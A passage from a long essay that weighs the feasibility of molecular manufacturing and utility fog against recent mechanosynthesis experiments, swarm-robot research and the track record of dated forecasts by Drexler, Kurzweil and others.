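Jones considered contamination more serious. A stray molecule caught between two sliding parts can break bonds and start reactions that ruin the machine. The designers would seal the moving parts in a near-perfect vacuum, but a factory has to take in raw materials and a medical robot has to work in blood. Their valves would have to admit the right molecules while keeping out water and oxygen almost completely. Cells can tolerate the wrong molecules that their pumps sometimes let through. Forrest agreed that nobody could keep such a system clean with existing technology, but he thought that a machine built with every atom in place could keep itself clean. That may be true once such a machine exists, but someone would have to build the first one without it.

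During the same discussion, Jones said where he could imagine Drexler's technology working, which was "in ultrahigh vacuum at three degrees Kelvin".

### What the 2006 committee could not predict

The US Congress nearly ordered an official study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The New Atlantis, an American journal about technology and society, reported that a late change to a 2003 nanotechnology bill replaced "molecular manufacturing" with "molecular self-assembly", which chemists had already achieved. According to the same article, an official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group, had told a reporter that the group approached a senator's staff to get the study removed. The National Research Council committee that carried out the review considered Drexler's proposals anyway.

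Its report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), sided with neither camp. The committee accepted that one could calculate how such a system might perform, but held that nobody could yet reliably predict which reactions it could carry out, or its error rate, speed and energy efficiency. It recommended funding experiments that could be compared with the theory.

This was a fair judgement in 2006. The committee also conceded more to Drexler than Smalley had, because it would have had no reason to recommend experiments if it believed the machines were impossible.

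### A microscope turned round

CBN Nano Technologies in Ottawa, a company backed by the Canadian Bank Note Company and the Canadian government, has now done experiments of this kind. Freitas and Merkle have co-authored papers with its scientists.

In an ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope, a voltage drives a tiny current between a sharp metal tip and a surface. The current falls steeply as the gap widens, so it reveals the shape of the surface. Such a tip makes a poor chemical tool because nobody knows exactly how its last few atoms are arranged, and the arrangement changes whenever the tip touches something.

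Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, got round this by swapping the positions of the tip and the surface being built on. They build on the flat top of a silicon pyramid, which is the moving part of their microscope. Molecules stand on a second silicon surface facing the pyramid, and each serves as both the microscope's sharp tip and the chemical tool. The researchers know each molecule's structure because chemists made it in a flask, and when they have used one up they move sideways to the next.

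The molecule has a rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom in it. Three legs fix it to the surface. A pair of carbon atoms sits on the germanium, with an iodine atom on top as a protective cap. Some molecules land the wrong way up, but they look different in the microscope and the researchers avoid them.

To place a pair of carbon atoms, the researchers go through these steps:

1. They heat the pyramid to 1,200°C, usually for five minutes, which leaves a clean flat top tens of nanometres across. Then they coat it with hydrogen, which occupies the spare bonds of the silicon atoms and keeps them from reacting.
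2. They cool everything to about 4 kelvin (−269°C) in a vacuum of less than a trillionth of atmospheric pressure, and scan the flat top with one of the molecules to get a picture of the building site.
3. Using pulses of voltage, they knock two hydrogen atoms off the site. This leaves two silicon atoms ready to bond.
4. Away from the site, they raise the voltage until the iodine cap comes off the tool. The carbon atom underneath is now highly reactive.
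5. They line up the tool with the site and set the voltage to zero. They bring the two surfaces together by a fixed distance, draw them apart and scan again. If nothing has changed, they repeat the approach 50 picometres deeper, which is about a fifth of an atom's width.
6. Once a reaction has happened, they move to a fresh molecule and use it to photograph the result.

The zero voltage in the fifth step is important because it means that movement alone causes the transfer. In the Ottawa experiments, voltage is used only to prepare the site and the tool. Microscopists had already been making and breaking bonds with electric current for decades. Forrest's favourite example in 2005 was a 1999 experiment at Cornell, which used current to pick up a carbon monoxide molecule and drop it on an iron atom.

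Barrera and colleagues first used the method to remove single hydrogen atoms, which worked in 27 of 28 trials. They also calculated how bringing the surfaces together transfers an atom. When the surfaces are too far apart, an energy barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts, more than 3,000 times the thermal energy available at that temperature, keeps the hydrogen atom in place. As the surfaces approach, the barrier shrinks and then disappears, and the atom moves across.

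Joseph Lyding of the University of Illinois, writing in *Roadmap on Atomic-scale Semiconductor Devices* (2025), dates the use of microscope currents to remove hydrogen from silicon back 30 years. Adding atoms, which matters more for manufacturing, came in May 2026.

### Eighteen atoms in an X

Cowie and colleagues placed nine pairs of carbon atoms on silicon in the shape of an X. They also built a smaller structure in four stages, repeating each stage many times:

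| Stage | Successes | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place a pair of carbon atoms | 184 of 197 | 93% | 89–96% |
| Place a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% | 91–99% |
| Extend one pair to a chain of four | 45 of 49 | 92% | 81–97% |
| Extend the other pair to a chain of four | 27 of 32 | 84% | 68–93% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70 per cent chance of getting from the prepared site to the finished eight-atom structure without a mistake. The lower rate in the last row may be partly due to chance, since its interval overlaps all the others. But the researchers saw the same wrong product several times at that stage, probably because the neighbouring chain got in the way. If so, crowded structures will be harder to build than isolated ones.

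The last two stages matter most for Drexler's case because in them the tool forms a carbon-carbon bond, a step that factories building in diamond would need to repeat constantly. The pairs stayed unchanged for days to weeks at 4 kelvin while the researchers scanned over them.

This type of microscope does not identify elements, so the researchers had to infer what they had built. The tool looked different after each kind of reaction, and the pictures of the product closely matched simulations of the expected structure. The real picture of the four-atom chain lacked one feature of the simulated picture, which the researchers attributed to limited resolution. In *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026) made the same two-carbon structure by a different route, starting from ordinary gases. This is all good evidence for the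 carbon pairs, but somewhat weaker evidence for the four-atom chains, which nobody had reported before.

### The sticky finger is real

When the tool pulls away, it strains several bonds, and one of them has to break. If the carbon-germanium bond breaks, the carbon stays on the surface. If the carbon-silicon bond breaks, the carbon leaves with the tool. The silicon atom can also come out of the surface with the carbon still attached. Smalley's sticky finger was a real problem, and the experiments show how chemists can deal with it.

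Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that on bare silicon the tool left its carbon behind in only 107 of 197 trials, or 54 per cent. In many of the other trials, it pulled out a silicon atom. The same tool succeeded 93 per cent of the time on the surface that Cowie and colleagues had coated with hydrogen and prepared with two open bonds. Preparing the surface achieved much of what Smalley had thought would require extra fingers.

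Blue and colleagues then redesigned the tool so that it would always remove silicon. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which binds the pair more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 63 trials at 4 kelvin and all 100 trials at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They credit the carbon atom, though the shorter legs may also have helped. They used the tool to remove about ten atoms, one after another, to cut an L shape into the surface.

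The theory did less well. Calculations put the strengths of the carbon–germanium and carbon–silicon bonds within about 1 per cent of each other, with the carbon–silicon bond slightly weaker. On those figures alone, the tool should have kept its carbon about as often as it gave it up. The researchers did not rely on these calculations, which used small stand-in molecules. Still, the result is a reason for caution about the much longer lists of reactions for building diamond that Freitas and Merkle's group has so far worked out only on computers. Some of those reactions may also depend on a difference too small to calculate.

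Jones's worry about surfaces also proved relevant. When Blue and colleagues removed two silicon atoms from neighbouring rows, the remaining atoms rearranged into a new pair, even at 4 kelvin. The result was orderly and simulations could reproduce it, but a designer would have to foresee such changes at every step of a long job.

### Does this settle the debate?

A cryonics advocate concludes in Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis* that fat and sticky fingers are "design problems rather than fundamental prohibitions". This is right for the reactions that CBN has tried. Smalley said that mechanical motion could not produce precise chemistry without an enzyme-like tool in a liquid, but the Ottawa tool does it in a vacuum with a simple push and pull. Smalley based his "never" on a general principle, so a few clear exceptions are enough to refute it.

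His prediction of a very short list has held up better. So far the tools can remove hydrogen, remove silicon, add carbon to silicon and add carbon to carbon, and they all use the same reactive pair of carbon atoms. A foglet's shell needs aluminium and oxygen, and nobody has published a mechanical reaction of this kind for either. But CBN published the first of these reactions only in December 2025 and has already improved one tool from removing silicon some of the time to removing it in every trial. This suggests that chemists can lengthen the list by designing new tools. According to Biostasis, conference abstracts indicate that carbon groups with hydrogen attached come next.

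The published results on the inverted microscope all come from CBN, which wants to sell the technology and has filed patents on it. The company treats the underlying data as proprietary, though academics can ask to see it. Independent replication would therefore be very valuable. A laboratory would need a low-temperature microscope, the special silicon pyramids and a supply of the molecule to do it.

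Other groups have shown with ordinary microscopes that mechanical force can make and break bonds. In 2003, the year the letters were published, Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues at Osaka University used gentle contact to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put atoms back. By 2008, members of the same group had exchanged single atoms between the microscope's tip and a surface at room temperature. These results make CBN's general claim easy to believe, but they do not confirm its success rates.

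In 2005, the year Smalley died, Jones asked advocates of molecular manufacturing to work with microscopists on real reactions, and Freitas and Merkle later did roughly that. In a conversation recorded by Open Philanthropy (2014), Jones was still more hopeful about soft routes such as DNA than about hard machinery. The new experiments give him little reason to change his mind, because they took place in nearly the same cold vacuum conditions in which he had said Drexler's approach might work.

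### From 18 atoms to 5 quadrillion

Freitas's artificial red blood cell has 18 billion structural atoms, a billion times as many as the carbon X. A foglet has about 5 quadrillion. Mistakes become a problem in far smaller structures. If each step succeeds 93 per cent of the time, the chance of getting 100 steps right in a row is 0.93^100, or about one in 1,400. Even nine in a row, as in the X, would succeed only about half the time.

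Error correction could change this. If the researchers could spot and undo every failure, 100 steps would take about 108 attempts. They already photograph the site after each step, and Blue and colleagues once removed a stray silicon atom left by an earlier step. Some failures need a different repair. In nine of the 351 trials in the table, the tool removed a hydrogen atom next to the target, which a repair tool would have to replace. A group at the University of Alberta did this with an ordinary microscope tip in 2017.

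Drexler, though, expected about one mistake in a trillion operations, so that a factory could do most of its work without photographing the results to find and repair errors. A failure rate of 7 per cent is 70 billion times higher. All 163 attempts to remove silicon succeeded, but that record is compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 2 per cent. Demonstrating a rate of one in a trillion would take about 3 trillion trials without a mistake.

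Machines are even further from the speed they would need. Suppose a machine makes one transfer a minute, moving two atoms each time. That is probably generous, since each transfer in Ottawa involves several slow scans. A foglet would take 2.5 quadrillion transfers, or nearly five billion years, slightly more than the age of the Earth. To build one in an hour, a factory would need about 700,000 tools, each working at Drexler's rate of a million transfers a second.

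Running many tools at once would help, but this method does not obviously allow it. Barrera and colleagues have etched arrays of smaller pyramids about 4 microns apart to inspect their tops. A square centimetre would hold roughly 6 million of them. If each pyramid placed two atoms a minute, building a foglet would still take about 760 years. The tool molecules also land at random, so when one pyramid was above a tool, most of the others would be above bare silicon. Somebody would first have to arrange the tools in a regular grid.

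Each tool also works only once. It weighs about 20 times as much as the two carbon atoms it delivers, so building a kilogram of carbon structure would use up about 20 kilograms of tools. The factories Drexler proposed would reload their tools, but the Ottawa group has not yet shown how to do that.

The cold is another difficulty, although the results at 77 kelvin are encouraging. By the formula for thermal jitter, the parts shook about four times as much there as at 4 kelvin, and the tool still did not miss. Room temperature would only double the jitter again. But the rates of unwanted reactions rise exponentially with temperature. A rearrangement with an energy barrier of half an electronvolt, in atoms that vibrate 10 trillion times a second, would happen about once in a trillion years at 77 kelvin and about 40,000 times a second at room temperature. A structure or a bare reactive tool that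 lasts for weeks in the cold might not survive long enough to be useful in a warm factory. Stronger materials such as diamond have higher barriers, which is one reason the designers prefer them.

Nobody has used the method to build a solid part either. The longest carbon chain made this way has four atoms and lies against the silicon with both ends attached. A gear or a bearing would have to rise many layers above the surface, and a tool would have to cut it free. Jones's questions about friction and dirt will also remain open until someone makes two parts that slide against each other. Nobody can judge energy use, the last of the 2006 committee's unknowns, from an experiment that keeps a microscope at the temperature of liquid helium.

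A machine that copied itself would need to make all its own parts, including its tools. Chemists in Ottawa still make the tools in flasks by ordinary methods. Each tool has 17 carbon atoms, most of them in a rigid cage on three legs, and is more intricate than anything the microscope has built with it.

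## Can a swarm of robots behave like a material?

Foglets do no chemistry, so engineers can test much of what Hall promised without mechanosynthesis. They need robots that can link up, hold a load, flow into another shape and hold again. The robots do not have to be microscopic. Hall imagined a building site packed with foot-wide units that pass beams along hand over hand, and he expected foglets a millimetre across to manage nearly every physical task he had in mind. Filling an average house would take about a trillion of these millimetre-wide foglets.

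A group of twenty robots, each the size of a hockey puck, can now carry a person's weight and then flow. Much smaller robots, a third of a millimetre long, can run simple programs but cannot hold on to anything.

### Claytronics

The best-known attempt to build something like utility fog began at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 2000s. The computer scientists Seth Goldstein and Todd Mowry wanted a call between two people to produce a solid, moving copy of each in the other's room, much like Hall's "teleportation". In *Towards Programmable Matter*, Goldstein describes the long-term goal as a mass of small units that imitates the look, feel and motion of everyday objects. The project called the units catoms, short for claytronic atoms.

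According to Carnegie Mellon University's magazine, the two presented the idea at a meeting with Intel's research lab in Pittsburgh. They had two cylinders the size of salt shakers, ringed with magnets, which jumped slightly when given a lot of power. Jason Campbell of Intel asked how they would power millions of catoms, get rid of the heat and stop the catoms sticking together. He privately thought it would take 50 years but joined anyway.

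Five years later, in about 2009, the catoms were tubes 1 millimetre wide and 10 millimetres long. They used static electricity instead of magnets and could roll, but had no circuits inside. Campbell now expected programmable, millimetre-sized catoms to be ready for everyday use within five years.

Researchers made some progress on the hardware. FEMTO-ST, a French research institute, describes a later catom 6 millimetres long with a chip, a simple logic unit and a capacitor to store charge. In theory it could roll over once every 1.67 or 3.35 seconds, or about 1 to 2 millimetres a second, but it rolled on an electrified surface. Communications of the ACM reported that early catoms would draw their power from the table they sat on. A catom in the middle of a solid object could not draw power directly from the table.

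Intel closed the Pittsburgh lab in 2011, along with its sister labs in Berkeley and Seattle (Welsh, 2011, *Death of Intel Labs and what it means*). Losing the partner can't have helped claytronics, but because Intel shut all three labs, the closure is little evidence of how this project was going. Researchers still had to get the catoms to climb on one another, share power and work in large numbers, which would probably have taken years of hard engineering even with Intel's money.

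### A thousand robots that cannot hold on

In 2014 Michael Rubenstein and colleagues at Harvard got 1,024 small robots called Kilobots to arrange themselves into shapes such as a star and the letter K. Each was about 3 centimetres wide, contained about $14 of parts, and moved at roughly a centimetre a second on three stiff legs. Akst's *Collective Robot Behavior* explains that four "seed" robots anchored the shape and the others judged their distance from neighbours by the strength of an infrared signal, which reached 10 centimetres. Forming a shape took up to 12 hours.

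Getting Kilobots to arrange themselves into a star was an advance in control, because no central computer steered each robot. The swarm failed as a material, though it was never meant to be one. Kilobots do not attach to each other, so a finished star has no strength.

They also move only around the outside of the group. Elliot Hawkes, a mechanical engineer at the University of California, Santa Barbara, argued in a 2026 talk that this cannot work for large collectives. A cube of a billion units has a thousand along each side, and only about 6 million of them, or 0.6 per cent, are on the surface, so the rest have to wait to move.

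*A self-organizing robotic aggregate using solid and liquid-like collective states* (Saintyves, Spenko and Jaeger, 2024) describes the Granulobot, which did better on attachment. Its gear-like cylinders hold together with magnets and turn one another, so the group can behave as a stiff solid or a flowing liquid. Hawkes, who has a rival design, objects that rolling units in the middle of a big group would get stuck.

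### Twenty robots that melt

Hawkes's group modelled its approach on embryos, in which cells slide past their neighbours without letting go. In the simplest case, four cells form a tall diamond. The top and bottom cells push in between the other two, making the diamond short and wide. Thousands of these swaps can stretch a block of tissue while keeping it in one piece.

In *Material-like robotic collectives with spatiotemporal control of strength and shape*, published in *Science* in 2025, the group reproduced the swap with 20 disc-shaped robots. According to Kristof's *Robots as Materials?*, each is 70 millimetres wide. Each robot has eight motorised gears around its edge, which push against its neighbours' gears, and magnets that turn freely so that any two robots can stick together. According to UC Santa Barbara's *How to get a robot collective to act like a smart material*, each robot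 determines which way to push using light sensors on its top, behind polarising filters, that detect the direction of a polarised lamp. The robots do not communicate, and all follow the same rule.

With the motors off, the collective held 700 newtons, about the weight of an adult and 500 times that of one robot. When the gears pushed with a fluctuating force, the collective softened and the load sank. The researchers could soften one side so that the load on it sank while the other side still held up its load. They also made the robots close a gap in the collective and form a bridge that then hardened.

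With fluctuation, the robots could change shape using a half or a third of the average power that a steady push required, but they took longer, so the total energy was about the same.

This is the best evidence so far for the principle behind Hall's walking sheets, that a tightly packed mass can rearrange itself while its members stay attached. It is less encouraging about strength, because Hall expected flowing fog to keep half its strength across the direction of flow, but these robots could hold less as the fluctuations grew and in the extreme case behaved almost like a fluid.

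The demonstrations also needed considerable help, and Hawkes acknowledged "a lot of cheating". A graduate student steered the robots with lamps, sometimes over many attempts, and two robots lost gears on camera. The robots work only in a flat layer, and one demonstration required placing them on glass beads to reduce friction.

UC Santa Barbara reports that the system works in simulations with larger numbers of smaller units. But Hawkes thought that rigid robots near the centre of a collective of a million would jam, and that the units would have to be soft enough to deform as cells do. His group has tried a soft version but has not published it.

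### A computer smaller than a grain of salt

*Microscopic Robots That Sense, Think, Act, and Compute* (Lassiter, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot at the other end of the scale. The team, from the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan, fitted solar cells, a temperature sensor, a processor and memory into a slab of silicon 340 microns long, 210 wide and 50 thick. The robot is only about three times as long as a foglet's full armspan, but it has nearly 300 times the volume of a foglet's body and arms.

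The robot runs on about 100 nanowatts and has roughly 500 bits of memory, enough for 32 instructions. It works only in liquid. Electrodes on its surface create an electric field that moves charged particles in the water, and these drag the water along, carrying the robot with it. Flashes of light load a program, and the robot can then act on its own. In one test, it turned in place in warm water and swam off in an arc when the water cooled.

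The robot moves at 3 to 5 microns a second, so it takes more than a minute to travel its own length. Penn Engineering's *Penn and Michigan Create World’s Smallest Programmable, Autonomous Robots* (2025) gives a top speed of one body length per second, around a hundred times faster. That figure probably comes from simpler robots without a computer, which the same laboratory has driven at nearly a millimetre a second.

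Lassiter and colleagues say their robots cost under $1 each, but they also report paying around $10,000 per square millimetre for about 100 copies of the chip. At most 14 robots fit in a square millimetre, so each one cost about $7, or more if some fail. Their estimate of a cent each in mass production is more plausible, because a full silicon wafer would hold more than half a million robots.

No existing machine combines all the properties in the middle column of this table:

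| Property | Best real example | Foglet as designed |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Microrobot, 0.34 mm long | 0.1 mm across, arms extended |
| Arms | None on the microrobot; eight gears on the Santa Barbara disc | Twelve telescoping arms with fingers |
| Strength | 20 discs hold 700 newtons | 1,000 psi, or roughly 0.02 newtons per arm |
| Onboard computing (at microscopic size) | Microrobot, about 500 bits of memory | A billion instructions a second |
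| Power supply (at microscopic size) | Microrobot, about 100 nanowatts from light | Electricity through the grips, with a hydrogen reserve |
| Communication between units | Kilobots, infrared over 10 cm | Electrical and optical links through every grip |
| Number working together | 1,024 Kilobots | About a quadrillion in a house |
| Unit cost | Microrobot, several dollars now, perhaps 1 cent in bulk | A billionth of a cent |

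### What changes with size

Making a robot ten times smaller in every dimension reduces its weight and the energy it can store a thousandfold, because both depend on volume. The strength of its arms depends on their cross-section, so it falls only a hundredfold, and its tendency to stick to things it touches falls only tenfold. Relative to its weight, the small robot is therefore ten times stronger and a hundred times stickier than the large one.

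Hall's design uses the gain in strength. By his figures, a foglet's arm could hold roughly ten million times the foglet's weight, so gravity would hardly affect the foglet.

The grip is harder to achieve because the arms in Hall's design have to carry 100,000 psi. Two magnets with a field of 1 tesla between them pull together at about 58 psi, and static electricity across a tiny air gap produces perhaps 6 psi, so neither could replace the interlocking fingers in Hall's drawings. The Pennsylvania team's microrobots have no moving parts. Marc Miskin, who leads the team, told Penn Engineering that "very tiny legs and arms are easy to break" and very hard to build.

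Stickiness would probably not stop a foglet's main motors, but it might well jam the much weaker motors that swing the arms and open the fingers. A film of moisture between two foglet bodies might pull with a few millionths of a newton, which is thousands of times a foglet's weight but less than a thousandth of the force in one arm.

A foglet could store very little energy. A lithium battery that filled its whole body would hold about a millionth of a joule, enough to run Hall's low-power computer for around five minutes. Light can power a lone microrobot, but in a mass of fog it would reach only the outermost layers. The foglets would therefore have to pass power to one another, and under full load each would handle about half a watt, five million times the microrobot's entire power supply. Hall expected fog to work that hard very rarely, but even gentle work would need far more power than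 the microrobot has.

A small robot by itself cools almost instantly because it has a lot of surface for its volume, but robots packed together lose that advantage. If a fog wall 10 centimetres thick conducted heat as poorly as foam insulation, and every computer in it ran at 3 nanowatts, its centre would be roughly 100°C hotter than its faces. Doubling the thickness would quadruple the difference, so Hall's plan to put idle computers on standby is essential.

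### Telling a quadrillion robots what to do

Having a computer plan every robot's move looks impractical for a large swarm. Twenty hexagonal tiles can join up in about 2.6 trillion ways, and each extra tile multiplies that number by about five. In 2010 Feili Hou and Wei-Min Shen of the University of Southern California proved that finding the shortest sequence of moves between two arrangements is NP-complete for one common type of modular robot. This means that no known method stays fast as the number of robots grows.

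Hall's fog avoids much of this difficulty because it does not need the shortest plan for rearranging its foglets, and any foglet can take the place of any other. In his "Fog" mode, a chair can appear without the foglets rearranging.

The foglets still need instructions. Sending a separate 100-byte message to each of a quadrillion foglets would mean transmitting 100 million gigabytes, which would take more than a day at a terabyte a second. Broadcasting one short rule, such as "everything inside this outline is now wood", would be much quicker. The Santa Barbara robots already work from a single broadcast, though it specifies only a direction.

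Hall's rule also requires each foglet to determine its own position. Kilobots calculate theirs from their neighbours, starting from the four seeds. Foglets could count links from a wall, but a room 5 metres wide is 50,000 foglets across, some of them will be broken, and a moving foglet changes neighbours thousands of times a second. An outside lamp couldn't guide them either. Hawkes says the light method won't work in the long run, because every robot has to be in view of the lamp.

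Hall had already rejected central control. *Distributed Control of Microscopic Robots in Biomedical Applications* (2006) recommends that microscopic robots react to what they sense locally. Hawkes would like to try this by having each robot measure the force on it and move more when the force is high, so that the group spreads its load, but his present robots sense only light. Foglets would also sense force, but someone would have to show that a quadrillion of them reacting this way would form a steady chair instead of a shaking one.

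### Cost and design

Money is the main obstacle to closing some of the gaps in the table. Chip factories could make microrobots by the billion, and Lassiter and colleagues think a newer manufacturing process could increase the robots' memory nearly a hundredfold. But even at a cent each, a trillion millimetre-sized foglets would cost $10 billion, and a quadrillion of Hall's smaller ones would cost $10 trillion.

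A nanofactory might bring the price down, but it can only build what somebody has designed. Nobody has demonstrated a microscopic hand that grips with the strength Hall's design requires and lets go thousands of times a second, a way to carry power through a mass whose connections keep changing, or a collective that flows in three dimensions without jamming. Hawkes thinks he could make the Santa Barbara robots three or four times smaller with the tiny motors used in pagers, but going further would require a different kind of motor, and a foglet is 700 times smaller than the current robots.

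Engineers could study several of these problems now with Hall's foot-wide foglets. With thirteen, they could surround one foglet completely and test whether it can change neighbours while the others carry a load. With a few hundred, they could test whether sheets of foglets can move past one another without jamming. Large foglets are weaker for their weight than small ones, so a collapse would not prove that small ones would fail, but the experiments would show whether the twelve-armed design and its control software work at all.

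## How dated predictions have turned out

In August 1995 *Wired* magazine asked five people when they expected a molecular assembler and when they expected machines to repair human cells. Three of them were Drexler, Hall and Smalley, who later became Drexler's best-known opponent. The other two were Robert Birge, a chemist at Syracuse University who worked on computer memories made from proteins, and Donald Brenner, a materials scientist at North Carolina State University who had devised a widely used method for simulating carbon and hydrogen atoms.

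| Panellist | Molecular assembler | Cell repair |
|---|---|---|
| Smalley | 2000 | 2010 |
| Birge | 2005 | 2030 |
| Hall | 2010 | 2050 |
| Drexler | 2015 | 2018 |
| Brenner | 2025 | 2035 |

All five assembler dates have passed, and nobody has built an assembler in Drexler's sense. Two of the cell-repair dates have also passed. The middle forecast put the assembler 15 years away, less than half the 31 years that have gone by since.

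The panellists also disagreed about how much work would remain once assemblers existed. Drexler expected cell repair three years after the assembler, while Hall expected it forty years after.

### What Smalley may have meant

Smalley gave the earliest date for both machines. He admired Drexler at the time and told *Reason* that he had given Drexler's books to the governors of his university. Two years after the panel, Pescovitz reported in *Scientists Pursue an Atomic Bricklayer* that Smalley saw "no sensible way of telling" when the technology would take off. By 2001, Smalley said that Drexler's robots would "never" arrive.

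Smalley may have had a modest machine in mind in 1995. He had told Reason magazine that "a great milestone" would be two carbon nanotube fingers that could pick something up between them. In December 1999 Philip Kim and Charles Lieber of Harvard reported nanotube tweezers that did this with clumps of material less than a micron across. If Smalley meant something like that, he was nearly right, although the clumps were far larger than molecules.

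Even in 1997 he had not ruled out building with atoms. He thought a robot's finger could not do it alone, but with a catalyst or enzyme at the fingertip, he told Pescovitz, "I think you can do it." He was doubtful about a universal assembler small enough for billions to fit in a coffee cup.

A loose definition of "assembler" would make some of the other dates correct too. In 2013, two years before Drexler's date, David Leigh's group at the University of Manchester reported a molecular machine in which a ring moved along a track, picked up three amino acids and joined them in order. But the machine could make only the one short chain its track specified. Drexler and Hall probably meant far more than this, since both had written about machines that could build a wide range of products.

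### Fifteen years, then twenty

Drexler disliked being asked for dates. At the 1992 Senate hearing he gave Gore what he said was his usual answer, 15 years, which meant 2007. In a 1993 *Wired* article, he wrote that trends in miniaturisation pointed to "remarkable results around 2015". He expected devices to shrink to the size of molecules and a million 1993 supercomputers to fit in a pocket.

He was partly right about size. By 2015 the narrowest parts of the transistors in the best chips were about 8 nanometres wide, roughly the size of a large protein. He was far too optimistic about computing power. The fastest computer of mid-1993 did about 60 billion calculations a second, so a million of them would do 60 million billion. The fastest computer in 2015 did just over half that and drew about 18 megawatts. A good phone that year could match perhaps a few of the 1993 machines.

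Merkle gave a similar date, according to *Nanotech* (Platt, 1993). He expected real results in "maybe twenty years' time" if people made the right decisions. Mark Voelker, a graduate student who had built a microscope with two tips, thought people might be able to build three-dimensional structures before 2000 by stacking layers one molecule thick.

Drexler had given 2015 as the year for the assembler. In January of that year, according to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015* (2015), he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised project could possibly build them in that time. Nobody organised such a project, and no nanofactory was built in those ten years, so this forecast was correct.

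In 1992, Drexler said major applications were 15 years away. In 1995 he said an assembler was 20 years away, and in 2015 he said nanofactories were more than 10 years away. These are different milestones, but by his estimates the goal had not come much closer.

He can fairly answer that the funding never came. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, one of the few organisations devoted to the subject, had revenue of $2,194 in 2013. But this defence also weakens the forecasts, because if the date depends on a large research programme, anyone using the date has to predict the programme too.

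### Marking Kurzweil

Kurzweil has made enough dated predictions for other people to score his record. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he described the world of 2009 in detail. Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, divided the description into 172 predictions and asked volunteers to mark each on a five-point scale from true to false.

Nine volunteers marked 42 per cent of Kurzweil's predictions true or weakly true and 46 per cent false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, marked 30 per cent true and 57 per cent false. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 correct in one version and 127 of 147 in another, or 94 and 86 per cent. Armstrong concluded that Kurzweil was "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

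Kurzweil may have counted differently, for example by treating several linked claims as one. He also had a reason to grade his own predictions generously. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that his ventures depended on the credibility of his vision. One of them, Singularity University, charged $15,000 for a nine-day course.

The independent scores also have a weakness, which is that they count easy and hard predictions equally. One volunteer had to mark Kurzweil wrong for predicting intelligent roads for long-distance travel, and right for adding that local roads would still be mostly conventional. It is hard to say how impressive 42 per cent is without knowing how well an ordinary informed person would have done in 1999.

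Armstrong repeated the exercise in 2020 with Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019. Thirty-four volunteers judged 105 statements, marking about 24 per cent true or weakly true and 65 per cent false or weakly false. These twenty-year forecasts did clearly worse than the ten-year ones.

The volunteers all agreed that five of the statements were false, and most of those were about realistic virtual contact between people. One was that an all-enveloping environment for the sense of touch would be widely available and "fully convincing". This is close to what Hall wanted from utility fog. Kurzweil did well on privacy, foreseeing that people would use almost unbreakable encryption while databases recorded nearly everything they did.

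### AI and nanobots

Kurzweil's predictions about software have been much more accurate than his predictions about new kinds of hardware. He expected speech recognition and automatic translation to be in everyday use by 2019, and they arrived at roughly that time. He also expected chips built from three-dimensional lattices of carbon nanotubes to be common by then, but chipmakers still use silicon.

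The same difference shows up in his two most important dates. Since 1999, he has predicted human-level AI by 2029, which many people at the time thought absurdly early. AI systems now write large programs and prove new theorems, so the date looks reasonable and may even turn out to be too late.

His forecast of full-scale molecular manufacturing in the 2020s has gone badly. More than half the decade has passed, and the largest carbon pattern in the 2026 mechanosynthesis experiments has 18 atoms. His date for nanobots in the brain, the 2030s, has not yet arrived.

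Kurzweil's success with AI gives little support to his dates for nanobots. He forecast AI mainly from the growth of computing power, which developers could use directly to train better systems. More computing power also helps chemists simulate reactions, but they still need a machine that can carry the reactions out.

### Estimates with reasons attached

Open Philanthropy looked into atomically precise manufacturing in 2015 while deciding whether to fund work on its dangers. Its report, *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing*, drew mainly on conversations with five people and found no consensus on whether the technology was feasible or when it might arrive.

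Drexler and Chris Phoenix, of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, thought that a version powerful enough to change society might be possible within a decade, given substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. Jones, the physicist Philip Moriarty and Adam Marblestone of MIT thought it was further away. That decade is over, but neither condition was met, so Drexler and Phoenix's prediction remains untested. The interviewees also thought that a sudden leap would be very unlikely to surprise anyone following the field closely, unless a government ran a secret project.

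Ben Snodin, a researcher with a relevant PhD, estimated the chance that a technology could do roughly what a nanofactory is meant to do, including versions with softer machinery than Drexler's. In *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area* (2022), he put the chance that this is possible between 20 and 70 per cent. His middle estimate for its arrival, assuming it is possible, was 2110.

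He gave it a 4 to 5 per cent chance of arriving by 2040. About 3 percentage points came from the possibility that AI would first transform the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. He got that figure by multiplying a 16 per cent chance of such AI by 2040, a 50 per cent chance that the nanotechnology is possible, and a 40 per cent chance that it would follow by 2040 if both were true. He added 1 to 2 percentage points for the technology arriving without help from such AI.

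Snodin called these numbers "very made up and not stable", but he set out his reasoning, so readers can change the parts they disagree with. The 16 per cent for AI now looks much too low. Raising it to 80 per cent and changing nothing else would increase the 3 per cent to 16 per cent.

His estimate of past progress suggests a later date. He guessed that researchers had come perhaps 10 per cent of the way in 35 years. At that pace, the other 90 per cent would take another 315 years, so even a date of 2110 would require progress about three and a half times as fast. The economist Robin Hanson had guessed in 2013 that it would take 100 to 300 years.

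Snodin thought that building with microscope tips was not the most promising approach, and he named the Canadian Bank Note project as one of the main efforts using it. But he thought that if the technology proved easier than it looked, quick progress with this method was perhaps the most likely reason. The company's recent experiments are progress of this kind, although on a tiny scale, and are a good reason to raise his estimate a little.

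### Odds from small markets

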